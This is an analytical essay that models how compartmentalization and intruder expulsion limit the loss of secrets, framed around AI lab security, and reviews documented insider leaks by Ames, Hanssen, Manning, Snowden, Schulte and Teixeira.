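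The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The 9/11 Commission accepted that "counterintelligence concerns are still real" and didn't propose to show everyone everything. It wanted agencies to separate the information in a report from how they had obtained it, and to circulate the information as widely as possible. Users could search across agencies' databases and ask for more detail, which they would get if the network's rules allowed it, and each query would leave an audit trail. The controls would apply to the data rather than to the network as a whole, much as Kindervag proposed for companies six years later.

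According to the Center for Public Integrity, Congress passed an intelligence reform act in 2004 that required agencies to share terrorism information. Later rules are meant to allow sharing while still limiting access. Under the 2009 order, an agency may pass classified information to another agency without the originator's consent, unless the originator has marked it as requiring consent. The recipients still need clearance and a need to know. ODNI requires even SCI to be "discoverable", so that an authorised analyst can find out that it exists. Defense Daily reported that a further executive order told agencies to set up programs for detecting insider threats and to appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing of classified information.

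Under an assumed breach, the risk of sharing material depends on how many accounts can open it. Suppose each account has a one in a thousand chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder gets at least one account is about 2 per cent for a list of 20 and about 39 per cent for a database open to 500 people. The Commission's split between findings and sources would limit what such an intruder learned, because most of the 500 accounts could open only the findings. But if a search tool shows which restricted reports exist, the intruder can use it to choose which accounts to go after next.

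## How much can compartments reduce what an intruder collects?

How much an intruder collects depends largely on how quickly they can move between compartments and how much time they have. A simple model with one rate for each illustrates how the two combine. The rates are invented, and real ones may differ a great deal between labs and between intruders.

If the lab with 200 secrets and ten new ones a month divides them equally among ten compartments, each compartment starts with 20 secrets and adds one a month. An intruder controls an account in one compartment and reaches each of the other nine at a rate of *λ* (lambda) per month. Defenders remove the intruder from the whole lab at a rate of *δ* (delta) per month. Both rates stay the same however long the intruder has been inside.

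### Barriers without expulsion

If nobody expels the intruder, the expected share of the other compartments reached by month *T* is

1 − e^(−*λT*).

At *λ* = 0.05, roughly a one-in-twenty chance per compartment per month, the share is 45 per cent after a year and 83 per cent after three. Better barriers postpone the loss. If the lab halves *λ*, the intruder needs six years instead of three to reach 83 per cent.

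Perfect barriers (*λ* = 0) would confine the intruder to the first compartment. The intruder would still take that compartment's 20 secrets and one more every month, reaching 56 after three years, and the total would keep growing.

### Barriers with expulsion

Now suppose defenders do expel the intruder, at rate *δ*. For any one of the other compartments, either the intruder gets in first or the defenders act first. The chance that the intruder gets in first, and so the expected share of the other compartments reached, is

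*λ* / (*λ* + *δ*).

At *δ* = 0.1, the intruder on average stays for 1/*δ*, or ten months, and reaches one third of the other compartments. Halving *λ* or doubling *δ* lowers the average share reached to one fifth. With the original rates, about 18 per cent of intruders never leave the first compartment and about 2 per cent reach all nine others.

The next table counts secrets instead of compartments. An intruder who gets into a compartment late can still read its archive, so the count includes everything written there up to the end of the intruder's stay.

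| Defences | Expected secrets lost |
|---|---|
| No compartments, no expulsion, over three years | 560 |
| Ten compartments, no expulsion, over three years | 477 |
| No compartments, expulsion after ten months on average | 300 |
| Ten compartments, expulsion after ten months on average | 140 |

Over three years, compartments alone protect only about 15 per cent of the secrets. Expelling the intruder from a lab without compartments ends the leak, but by then the intruder has read everything the lab had. The lab needs both to turn a standing compromise into a limited, one-off loss, because compartments limit how much the intruder can read and expulsion limits how long the intruder has to read it.

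Halving *λ* and doubling *δ* have the same effect on the share of compartments reached, but doubling *δ* reduces the number of secrets taken by more. Halving *λ* reduces the expected loss from 140 secrets to 98. Doubling *δ* reduces it to 77, because the intruder also copies less new work from the compartments they already hold.

### Removing an intruder nobody has noticed

A defender can expel an intruder without first detecting one, by retaking control of the system on a schedule. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2012) models a game in which an attacker periodically takes complete control of a system in secret. Neither side knows who is in control until it makes a move, according to *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders.

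For a lab, this would mean replacing every password, key and software installation at once. Suppose it does so every ten months, and an intruder breaks in at a random point in the cycle. On average, the intruder stays five months and reaches 21 per cent of the other compartments at *λ* = 0.05, even if no one detects them. The lab also has to close the original way in, or the intruder can return.

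A complete reset is disruptive, so a lab may prefer to clean one compartment at a time. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes simulations in which small network enclaves slowed the spread of malware and caused shorter delays when defenders cleaned them.

But piecemeal cleaning lets the intruder come back from a compartment that the defenders haven't reached yet. Suppose they clean each compartment at a rate *δ* of 0.1 a month, while the intruder attacks at a rate *λ* of 0.05 a month from each compartment it still holds. Under a standard approximation from the study of epidemics, the intruder holds 1 − *δ*/9*λ* of the compartments in the long run, or 78 per cent. The intrusion dies out only if *δ* is above 9*λ*, which means cleaning every compartment more often than about every ten weeks. *Targeted Quarantine Strategies Mitigate SIS-model Cyber Epidemics on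 Complex Networks* (2026) cites work on how finer segmentation shifts thresholds of this kind.

### Starting from a shared system

So far the intruder has started in an ordinary compartment. Let *q* be the probability that they start with a shared administrative system instead and can open every compartment immediately. The expected share of the other compartments reached becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*) *λ* / (*λ* + *δ*).

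At *q* = 0.3 this rises from 33 to 53 per cent. Perfect barriers between compartments would only bring it down to 30 per cent. At these values, halving *q* would bring it down to 43 per cent and halving *λ* to 44, so the two help about equally.

The value of *q* depends on who is logged in where. Powell (2019), in *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, mapped a real Windows network of 3,791 systems. An intruder who used only the administrator accounts stored permanently on each machine could move from an average machine to about three others. Adding the credentials that people leave on a machine while logged in raised the average to 373. On 78 of the 1,877 workstations, or 4 per cent, an intruder would have been one step from an account that controlled the whole network.

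Those numbers are for a single network, and Powell warns against generalising from them. The 4 per cent also holds only if the intruder picks workstations at random. An intruder who can work out who the administrators are will target them, so *q* could be much higher for a skilled attacker than for a careless one.

### Fifty trusted employees

An insider already has access to the first compartment. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with Nevo, who researches the theft of model weights at RAND. He supposed that 50 employees can read a model's weights and that the head of the lab is 98 per cent confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is then 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of a leak is nearly two-thirds. Nevo doubted that any lab's chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that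 much confidence, given that someone might bribe or extort them or appeal to their ideology.

Now suppose the lab divides its secrets into five equal parts and gives each part to a separate group of ten. The chance that at least one of the 50 people leaks something is still 64 per cent. But the chance that any given group contains a leaker is only 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10), so the expected share of the secrets lost falls from 64 per cent to 18. The chance of losing all five parts is about one in 5,000.

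The groups have to stay separate. If every employee works in two of the five groups, each group has 20 members and the expected loss rises to 33 per cent. If the groups don't overlap but the lab hires two administrators who can read all five parts, and trusts them equally, the expected loss is about 22 per cent.

Nevo's calculation treats the employees as independent, but they may not be. The same problem arises with software flaws. In an example from *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), a machine has 15 flaws in one web framework, each with a 2 per cent chance of exploitation. Treating them as independent gives a 26 per cent chance that an attacker exploits at least one, while treating the framework as a single unit gives about 2 per cent.

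If one cause, such as a political crisis, would lead either all 50 employees or none to leak, the chance of a leak falls from 64 per cent to 2 per cent. But any leak would then expose all five parts, so dividing the staff achieves nothing. Real employees presumably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, since some motives are personal and others are shared.

### An intruder who gets better at crossing

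The constant *λ* may be the least realistic assumption, although it is often used in published models. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) analyses attack graphs, which are maps of the steps an attacker could take through a network. It assumes that one successful attack doesn't change the odds of the next and that the attacker doesn't improve during the operation. It justifies the second assumption by arguing that the odds change slowly, over days or weeks. That is reasonable for a quick attack but not for an intruder who stays for a year.

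An intruder who stays has more places to attack from as well as more time. *Farsighted Risk Mitigation of Lateral Movement Using Dynamic Cognitive Honeypots* (2020) models an intruder who keeps control of every captured machine and attacks from all of them at once. If the intruder in the ten-compartment lab did this, spreading at a rate of 0.05 from each compartment held to each one not yet reached, the expected share would rise from 33 to 57 per cent.

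Crossing into another compartment also risks detection. In Powell's later simulations, the intruder has a 10 per cent chance of being detected at each new system, and detection on any one system ends the whole intrusion. The cumulative chance of detection is 19 per cent after two systems and 27 per cent after three (the paper prints 18 and 24). If every crossing between compartments carried the same risk, on top of the existing *δ*, and defenders stopped a detected intruder before they copied anything, the expected share in the basic model would fall from 33 per cent to 25. An intruder who stays in the first compartment avoids this risk.

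### Barriers with the same weakness

Whether crossings are independent has little effect on the average share an intruder collects. Suppose a single stolen key opens all nine other compartments and the intruder finds it at a rate of 0.05 a month. The expected share is still one third, but the intruder now gets either all nine or none of them, so the chance of losing all ten compartments rises from 2 per cent to 33 per cent. This matters a great deal to a lab that could survive the loss of any three compartments but not of all ten.

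Shared weaknesses are common enough to worry about. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025), in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, acknowledge that routes through a network aren't independent when an attacker uses one stolen credential on several of them. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) compared entries in a public database of software flaws and found that different products sometimes share flaws. It therefore gives each pair of products a similarity score, where 0.5 means an attack on one has a 50 per cent chance of working on the other.

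A lab could use different suppliers for different compartments, a measure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include at ISL5, their highest level. In *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021) simulated attacks on networks with varied software. They found that variety didn't always improve security, because much depended on how many flaws the alternative products had. They also found that assuming different products' flaws are independent overstates the effort an attacker needs.

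### Secrets that are worth more together

Counting compartments also assumes that each is worth the same and that their values add up. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, extended the takeover game to several resources. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes the two main versions, one in which the attacker needs every resource and one in which a single resource is enough.

In the ten-compartment lab, the chance of a serious loss is 2 per cent if the intruder needs all ten parts to use the secrets. But if staff have copied the same valuable training method into every compartment, the intruder has it from the first day, and the barriers don't protect it.

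Most research probably falls between these extremes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments to keep an adversary from the comprehensive knowledge needed to replicate a lab's capabilities in full, which suggests that secrets are worth more together than separately. If all the value lies in pairs of compartments, for instance because a data recipe is useful only with the matching training method, then with *λ* = 0.05 and *δ* = 0.1 the intruder ends up with 40 per cent of the ten compartments on average, including the first, but only 20 per cent of the pairs. Halving *λ* reduces these shares to 28 per cent of the compartments and 9 per cent of the pairs. Barriers are therefore worth more when secrets depend on one another, provided the lab puts related secrets in different compartments, though researchers who use those secrets together will want them in the same one.

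### A fuller model from MIT

The published model closest to the crossing-and-expulsion model comes from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. *A Model of Network Porosity* (Riordan, Lippmann and colleagues, 2016) describes dividing up a network as still "more of an art than a science" and presents a simulation for comparing designs. Instead of the single rate *λ*, the simulation uses a series of conditions. An attacker can move from one enclave to another only if a program in the second has a flaw, the first can send it data, the attacker has a way to exploit the flaw, no filter blocks the attempt, and an opportunity arises. Defenders patch programs and clean enclaves at set rates. If one machine trusts another's login, the simulation treats that trust as a program that nobody ever patches.

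In *Automatic Generation of Cyber Architectures Optimized for Security, Cost, and Mission Performance*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues used a model of this kind to search for good designs. In the model, each program acquired a new flaw every 65 days on average, and attackers typically needed five days to develop an attack and another five to use it. At the start, defenders patched every 30 days and cleaned each enclave once a year. The yearly cleaning rate came from the record of APT1, a state-sponsored group that stayed inside its victims' networks for about a year on average.

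With the whole network in one enclave, attackers controlled it 67 per cent of the time. When security was the only goal, the search produced a design with nine enclaves, and the average enclave was compromised 16.5 per cent of the time. The defenders cleaned every 351 days in this design instead of every 365, so more frequent cleaning can explain very little of the improvement. Some of it may have come from closing connections to the internet, because the search could reduce the number of programs with internet access from 15 to as few as three.

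A third design did better still, at 13 per cent, even with fewer enclaves and slower cleaning. It put some enclaves several steps away from the internet, so attackers needed a new flaw at each step. The simple model gives a similar result. If an intruder can reach the most valuable compartment only through another one, they must cross two barriers before the defenders act, and their chance of reaching it falls from one third to one ninth.

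These percentages come from simulations, and Wagner and colleagues left tests on real or emulated networks to future work. The percentages also measure how long attackers held an enclave, not how much they took. An attacker who holds an enclave for one day in eight may have time to copy its whole archive and each week's new work.

### Could a lab measure its own rates?

A lab can't get *λ* by counting the connections its rules block. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, reviewed earlier research and found no generally accepted single measure of network segmentation. Dube proposes the fraction of machine pairs that can't communicate directly. The sixteen-machine lab described earlier has 120 pairs, and its rules allow 40 of them to communicate directly, so it scores 67 per cent. Like the raw count, this score ignores movement through several machines and the danger of hubs.

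Tyagi and Murugesan's method comes closer to a crossing rate because it follows chains of connections. It gives each type of connection a rough probability that an attacker can use it to take over the next machine, higher for remote logins than for database traffic. It then estimates what percentage of the network an average intruder would eventually reach. Tyagi and Murugesan work for ColorTokens, which sells segmentation products, and the results depend heavily on the probabilities they choose. The method also doesn't model time, so a lab can use it to compare two network designs but not to estimate whether an intruder would need a month or three years to get across.

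## How did Ames, Hanssen, Manning and Snowden get across compartments?

Official inquiries have reconstructed how several insiders reached secrets outside their own work. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI spied for Moscow for years. Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, each copied a large archive within about a year and gave it to others to publish. All four had clearances and valid logins, so they started with access that an outside hacker would have had to gain.

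### Ames had a job that covered every case

From September 1983, Ames ran the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations in the CIA's Soviet-East European division. He checked whether the agency's Soviet informants were genuine and whether the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had discovered any of them. The job put him in a position to see every CIA operation involving Soviet intelligence officers worldwide, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). He was entitled to read all of these cases, so he didn't have to cross from one to another.

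In April 1985, in the middle of a divorce and worried about his debts, Ames went to the Soviet embassy in Washington and asked for $50,000. On 13 June he handed over documents that identified more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's best Soviet sources. He had carried five to seven pounds of messages out of headquarters in plastic bags, knowing that the CIA no longer checked what its staff took home. He later admitted compromising more than 100 operations, and ten of the sources he betrayed were executed.

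The CIA noticed the losses within months. In January 1986 the division sharply cut the number of people who could see new Soviet cases and the messages about them, and new cases then seemed to survive. The CIA learned of three more arrests in late 1987, but all three sources had been recruited before 1985. The new limits may have protected the newer cases. Ames would also have seen less of the new work anyway, because he had left for full-time Italian lessons in October 1985 and moved to Rome the following July. The committee's evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

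Ames still did a good deal of damage from Rome. He headed a branch there that dealt with Soviet operations, knew the true names of agents, and routinely took shopping bags full of documents out of the office. After he came back in 1989, he changed jobs about once a year, and most of the moves opened new material to him:

- As head of the Western Europe branch for three months, he saw virtually all the division's operations in that region.
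- On a promotion panel, he could read the personnel records of every operations officer at one grade.
- In the Counterintelligence Center, he had data on almost every double-agent operation that the United States controlled.

Need-to-know rules did little to stop Ames, because each new post gave him a need to know. His managers could have refused him the posts. He had a poor record and a serious drinking problem, and from November 1989 investigators had a tip from a colleague that he was living beyond his means.

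Secrecy around the investigation made things worse. The CIA assigned one investigator to follow up leads on its own staff, and because the inquiry was compartmented, he got little help or guidance. When he went on a two-month training course, nobody took over the Ames file. In December 1991 the agency moved Ames to its Counternarcotics Center because of the suspicions about him. It didn't tell his new managers about them until shortly before the FBI began its full investigation in 1993, so until then they had no reason to restrict what he could open.

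The move still reduced what he could deliver. "My lack of access frustrates me," he wrote to his Russian handlers in 1992, adding that it had been easier to hand over cables. He also now left packages at hidden sites, which held much less than the bundles he had passed in Rome. But the new job restricted his access only loosely. In June 1993, the FBI found about 144 classified documents in his work area, most of them unrelated to drugs. That autumn, a computer upgrade let him copy large numbers of files to floppy disks, but the FBI arrested him in February 1994 before he could pass them on.

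Investigators identified Ames mainly through his spending, helped by a list of who had known about the lost cases. In 1991, a joint CIA and FBI team identified 198 employees with access to those cases and picked out 29 for closer attention. The next year, the team matched deposits in Ames's bank accounts to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat in 1985 and 1986. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence pointed out that investigators could have made this comparison as early as 1986. A compartment's access list therefore limits who can leak and shortens the list of suspects after a leak.

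The same inquiry also found a case in which compartmentalization seems to have worked. Edward Lee Howard learned about some of the CIA's Moscow operations during his training, and he sold what he knew to the KGB after the agency dismissed him in 1983. In 1988, investigators counted 16 recruited sources lost in 1985 and 1986. Howard certainly knew about three and might have known about seven more, but he couldn't have betrayed the other six. His narrower access limited the damage he could do and gave investigators a reason to look for a second leak.

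### Hanssen used his jobs, then a shared case system

Hanssen spied in three periods, from 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001. He first found material in the closed file room of the FBI's New York office. While working on a criminal squad there, he spent hours reading Soviet espionage files and worked out who some of the FBI's most important sources were. Nobody restricted or monitored access to the room, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

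His jobs then gave him lawful access to information from many compartments. He managed the New York office's counterintelligence database. At headquarters, he worked in the Budget Unit, which collected sensitive information from the whole Intelligence Division to justify the division's spending to Congress, and in the Soviet Analytical Unit, which had access to the FBI's most sensitive operations against the Soviet Union. He told the inspectors that he found a second posting to the analytical unit "overwhelmingly attractive" because of the access it offered. Budget staff and analysts need to see many projects for the same reason that senior managers do, but they may attract less attention.

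In June 1985, Ames told the KGB that two of its officers, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov, secretly worked for the FBI. Hanssen volunteered to the KGB that October and named the same two men within two months. The KGB therefore had two independent sources on the same secrets, and the FBI later struggled to tell whether Ames or Hanssen had caused a given loss.

Hanssen could still get at a unit's work after he had left it. According to the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), he walked back into units where he had once worked, logged on to their separate computers and took what he wanted. He also turned up uninvited at classified meetings and picked up secrets from former colleagues over lunch. Removing people from an access list when they change jobs would have helped only if someone had enforced the list at the door and on each machine.

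From 1995, Hanssen was the FBI's liaison at a State Department office, where his duties took a few hours a day and nobody supervised him. His desk had a computer connected to the Automated Case Support system, the shared database that was meant to hold the documents from every FBI investigation. Agents could restrict a case to the people working on it or to the field office that had opened it. Hanssen got round these limits with his ordinary access rights:

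- As a headquarters supervisor, he could open cases that were supposedly restricted to a field office.
- Staff had left about 500 of the files he opened with weaker restrictions than they needed. Many users, particularly at headquarters, didn't know that they could restrict a file at all.
- Restricted documents often had a description field that anyone could read. Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing".
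- The same document might sit in a restricted case file and also in an open administrative one.

*Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser*, given for the FBI's new security division, confirmed that Hanssen hadn't needed to hack the system. Hanssen himself said, "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system."

He was also good at piecing together fragments of information. He read one file with poorly restricted access and worked out who the FBI suspected of being a spy. He then read that agents had removed surveillance devices from the suspect's home, and saw that nobody was adding documents to the file. He concluded that the FBI had closed the case and might start looking elsewhere, possibly at him.

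Hanssen searched the system for his own name, his home address and the places where he left packages for the Russians. The system logged these searches, which could have exposed him years earlier, but the FBI reviewed the logs only after someone had made an allegation.

#### Why New York lost less

Hanssen's searches of the FBI's case system exposed fewer sources in the New York field office than in Washington. New York's intelligence agents distrusted the system and generally refused to put certain national-security files on it, against FBI policy. Washington's agents often left out sensitive material too, but they uploaded enough for Hanssen to compromise many of the Russian units' sources. He put only two of New York's human sources at risk, and both were exposed because New York had sent paper documents to other offices, which uploaded them.

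This is better evidence than most that a barrier reduced a loss, because the same intruder searched the same system for both offices' secrets. The comparison is still rough, because the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs didn't publish how many sources each office had, and because Hanssen had worked in New York during his earlier periods of spying, when he could collect secrets there in person.

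It is also unclear how well the system's own restrictions would have worked. The commission thought they appeared to stop unauthorised access when staff used them properly, but the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that headquarters staff could easily override them. New York also had reason to doubt them after a 1995 test, in which its staff gave a student intern an ordinary account and challenged him to find weaknesses. He opened several restricted files in an afternoon. New York's secrets were probably safer off the shared system than they would have been behind its access rules.

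This caution had drawbacks for the FBI. If agents keep files off the shared system, colleagues elsewhere can't find information that might help them. Counterespionage squads also built separate databases that the FBI's security staff didn't control.

Hanssen handed over about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks in more than 20 years of spying. They included American plans for a nuclear war and the identities of dozens of human sources, at least three of whom were executed. The FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. Its records of who had read the Motorin and Martynov files were so poor that it couldn't draw up a list of suspects among its own staff. In late 2000 it received information that identified Hanssen, and agents arrested him in February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians.

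### Manning needed only the shared network

After the attacks of September 2001, agencies came under pressure to share more, and the State Department put many of its diplomatic cables on SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information up to Secret. Manning, an intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad from late 2009, used that network every day. She had a Top Secret clearance, and her job required her to read widely about the war.

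At her court-martial in 2013, Manning told the judge that an officer had sent the analysts a link to the cable database. Anyone on SIPRNet could open the database. She used a free program, wget, to download the cables automatically, then took them out on a rewritable disc. She had already copied the military's databases of incident reports from Iraq and Afghanistan, which analysts used in their normal work.

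In about four months, Manning sent WikiLeaks nearly 500,000 battlefield reports, about 250,000 cables and more than 700 files on detainees at Guantánamo Bay. A military judge convicted her of most of the charges but acquitted her of aiding the enemy.

Manning met hardly any barrier between her own work and the rest of the archive, so it is hard to say she crossed compartments. The rules forbade her to install the download program or remove the files, but nothing on the network prevented either. As an analyst in Iraq, she had a plausible need for some cables about Iraq, but no obvious need for those from most of the world's other embassies.

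Only the coarse limits held. None of the cables was Top Secret, because SIPRNet wasn't approved for such material, and the database held only cables the State Department had marked for sharing. Manning could also use a separate Top Secret network at work, but nearly everything she leaked came from SIPRNet.

In an online chat in May 2010, Manning told Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, what she had done, and he reported her. No security system had caught her. Later that year the State Department cut its cable database off from SIPRNet, which closed the route but also took the cables away from military analysts who had been using them properly.

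### Snowden was an administrator

Snowden worked for NSA contractors in Hawaii, first Dell and then, from spring 2013, Booz Allen Hamilton. At Dell he was a systems administrator, a role that can give one person access to many compartments.

The House Intelligence Committee concluded in its official account, *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), that Snowden began copying in bulk in the summer of 2012, using simple download programs, and that he used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' network drives. Snowden gave the other main account in his 2019 memoir, *Permanent Record*. He wrote that he had built a system called Heartbeat, which gathered documents from many agencies' internal sites into one place for staff to read, and that nearly all the documents he gave to journalists had come through it. In both accounts, he crossed compartments mostly by using a shared system.

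The NSA and Snowden disagree about whether he also used other people's logins. In a 2014 memorandum to Congress, the NSA wrote that a civilian colleague had typed his own password at Snowden's computer, and that Snowden captured it and used it to gain wider access. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

One boundary may have slowed Snowden down. He told the *South China Morning Post* in 2013 that he had taken the Booz Allen job because it gave him access to lists of computers the NSA had hacked. If that was true, his administrator rights hadn't been enough, and he had to change employers to get further. The change took a few months, and nobody stopped him. He flew to Hong Kong that May, and the first newspaper stories appeared in June.

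The size of the loss is disputed too. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that Snowden stole 1.5 million documents. Snowden told *Wired* in 2014 that official totals were too high, and that he had tried to leave traces that would let investigators separate the files he copied from those he only opened. The larger number may be more useful for measuring a blast radius, because an intruder with the same rights could have taken everything Snowden opened, but it is a poor measure of the harm he did.

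A critique published by Common Dreams (2016) called the House Intelligence Committee's public summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided, and The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and others vehemently denied its conclusions. Much of that argument concerns his character and motives, which matter less here than his access. The committee's claims about damage need careful reading. Its own summary of highlights cited a Defense Department review that had found 13 high-risk issues by June 2016, but for eight of these, the quoted warning about danger to American troops depended on Russia or China having obtained the information.

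### Did the reforms work?

The FBI loosened its controls on case files less than eight months after arresting Hanssen. Agents investigating the September 2001 attacks had complained that restricted files were hindering their work. In October, senior managers removed the automatic restrictions from 19 types of case and gave staff less than a day to ask for exceptions. They had a serious operational reason, but they barely consulted the FBI's security staff. The decision was also hard to reverse, since anyone might have read or copied the files in the meantime.

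The FBI introduced polygraph tests and a separate Security Division, and in 2003 it was preparing a system of financial disclosure. But that year the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that every counterintelligence agent at headquarters could still open every case in their division. The FBI didn't want to spend money fixing the old case system because it was about to replace it. Computer experts close to the project said the planned replacement also had severe security weaknesses, according to Route Fifty's *FBI relies on outdated security guides, sources say* (2005). GCN (2007) reported that auditors had found the FBI still had no single automated store for the warning signs it collected about its own staff.

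After Snowden's leaks, the NSA aimed its reforms at administrators. Its director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 that the agency would cut their number by about 90 per cent. Three years later, the Defense Department's Inspector General audited seven of the NSA's measures for controlling privileged access. The agency had carried out four at least in part: it had planned a new way of organising administrators' work, counted its administrators, required two people in data centres and machine rooms, and added a second login check for administrators.

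The auditors found that even these measures had gaps. The NSA didn't consistently lock its server racks, and it hadn't extended the second login check to all high-risk users. The other three measures mattered more for limiting how much one insider could take. The agency hadn't fully introduced software to monitor privileged users, and it hadn't effectively reduced the number of privileged users or the number of people authorised to move data on removable media. It couldn't show how far the number of privileged users had fallen because it had no reliable earlier count.

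More than three years after the first disclosures, the House Intelligence Committee also thought that the NSA and the other agencies hadn't done enough to prevent another massive leak. The CIA had already suffered one by then but didn't know about it.

#### Vault 7

In the spring of 2016, a CIA employee copied a large part of the agency's hacking tools and their documentation, which WikiLeaks began to publish in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. In October 2017, a CIA task force estimated that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The range is probably that wide because the agency had few records. Most of the sensitive tools weren't in compartments, staff shared administrator passwords, controls on removable drives were ineffective, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely.

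The network belonged to a unit that built hacking tools, and the task force found that the unit had put this work ahead of protecting its own systems. The network lacked the monitoring that might have revealed the copying. The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it, and the task force acknowledged that if a foreign state had taken the data without publishing it, the agency might still not know.

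A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, in 2022. Managers had removed some of his administrator rights after a dispute at work, but prosecutors showed that he regained them by restoring a server to an earlier state. They also showed that he copied a backup, which held material that many people had produced over a long time.

The task force thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks didn't have the folder of finished tools and source code, which was better protected. If that is right, even a fairly ordinary internal barrier kept some of the agency's most valuable files from someone who had administrator rights nearby.

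#### Teixeira

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared Top Secret material, including intelligence about the war in Ukraine, with acquaintances on Discord, an online chat service. He needed a Top Secret clearance to maintain the network, but his access went beyond what he needed for repairs, so he could also search the network for intelligence reports.

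The Air Force Inspector General, reporting on the case in December 2023, found that commanders had encouraged the computer staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings gave them more classified information than they needed and made it harder for colleagues to judge whether someone had a need to know. Staff sometimes worked alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed.

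Supervisors in Teixeira's unit saw him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022. In October they told him to stop his "deep dives" into it, and in January 2023 they learned that he was viewing material unrelated to his job. Some of them deliberately didn't report all they knew to security officials. The inspectors concluded that a full report could have shortened the leak by several months.

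Teixeira had much the same access as Snowden had ten years earlier, as a junior technician on a network full of other people's secrets. His leak shows that the armed forces hadn't applied the lesson of Snowden's leak everywhere. It doesn't show that the NSA's own reforms failed, because the two men worked for different organisations.

### Roles, shared systems and missing barriers

The table sorts the main routes by the kind of weakness each insider used.

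| Insider | A role that spanned compartments | A shared system | No effective barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Reviewed Soviet cases worldwide; later ran other branches | Little used until late 1993 | Carried bags of paper out unchecked |
| Hanssen | Budget and Soviet analysis posts | FBI case system | File room, old offices, meetings |
| Manning | Analyst with broad reading duties | Cable and battlefield databases | Anyone on the network could open the cables |
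| Snowden | Administrator | Network drives and a document collector | Bulk copying went unnoticed |
| Schulte | Former administrator | Server backup | Most tools weren't in compartments |
| Teixeira | Network technician | Top Secret network | Could browse and print freely |

Only a few of these routes involved breaking through a working control. Schulte regained rights that his managers had taken away, and the NSA accused Snowden of capturing a password. Hanssen once broke into a senior colleague's computer, then reported it himself as a demonstration of poor security. Apart from Schulte's, these incidents account for a small part of what the six insiders took.

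In the earlier ten-compartment model, most of the six insiders look like people who started with access to a shared system or a role that opened everything, which happens with probability *q*. Their cases provide little evidence about *λ*, the rate at which someone confined to one compartment gets into others. An organisation with similar weaknesses would gain more from shrinking its broad roles and shared systems than from strengthening the walls between ordinary projects.

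The cases also suggest that the model's expulsion rate of 0.1 a month was too high. Ames lasted about 106 months, which implies a rate of roughly 0.01. At 0.01, an intruder who enters each of the other compartments at a rate of 0.05 a month eventually reaches 83 per cent of them, up from one third in the original example. But one long case is a weak basis for an estimate, and Manning lasted only four months.

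### The spies nobody investigated

These cases are a biased sample. Inquiries usually begin because an organisation has lost a great deal, so they mostly cover people whom compartments failed to stop. Someone who tries to open a few restricted files, fails and gives up may never appear in a report. A spy who stays inside one compartment may cause too few losses for anyone to notice a pattern.

Suppose 100 insiders betray their employers. Ninety stay within one compartment, and investigators catch 10 per cent of them. The other ten reach many compartments and cause such obvious damage that investigators catch 80 per cent. The public record would then contain nine confined spies and eight with broad access. Compartments would have failed in nearly half of the known cases, but in only a tenth of all cases.

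The bias can also run the other way. The Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs cited 80 federal employees and contractors convicted of espionage between 1982 and 1999, and noted that such figures leave out spies whom nobody has detected or reported. Some of those may have had broad access and been more careful with their money than Ames. With leakers such as Manning and Snowden, however, publication reveals the loss even when the agency's own monitoring doesn't.

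Records of blocked attempts would help to correct for this. For some types of restricted case, the FBI's system hid the file from an unauthorised searcher and sent the agent in charge a "silent hit". Counting these alerts and checking what the searchers turned out to be doing would give some idea of how often a compartment stops someone. Agencies rarely publish such figures, partly because an intruder could learn from them which searches raise an alarm.

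## Does segmentation stop a patient intruder or only slow one down?

Security specialists disagree about this. Some hold that a patient attacker eventually gets through any barrier, so segmentation only delays the attacker, and the delay is worthless unless someone is watching. Others hold that a well-enforced boundary can close a route permanently, even if no one is watching.

In the ten-compartment model, the disagreement is about whether the crossing rate *λ* is small or zero, which a short test can't easily settle. At *λ* = 0.05 a month, an intruder has an 86 per cent chance of still being outside a given compartment after three months, but only a 17 per cent chance after three years. So if a red team of hired attackers gives up on a boundary after three months, it is more informative to know why they failed than that they failed.

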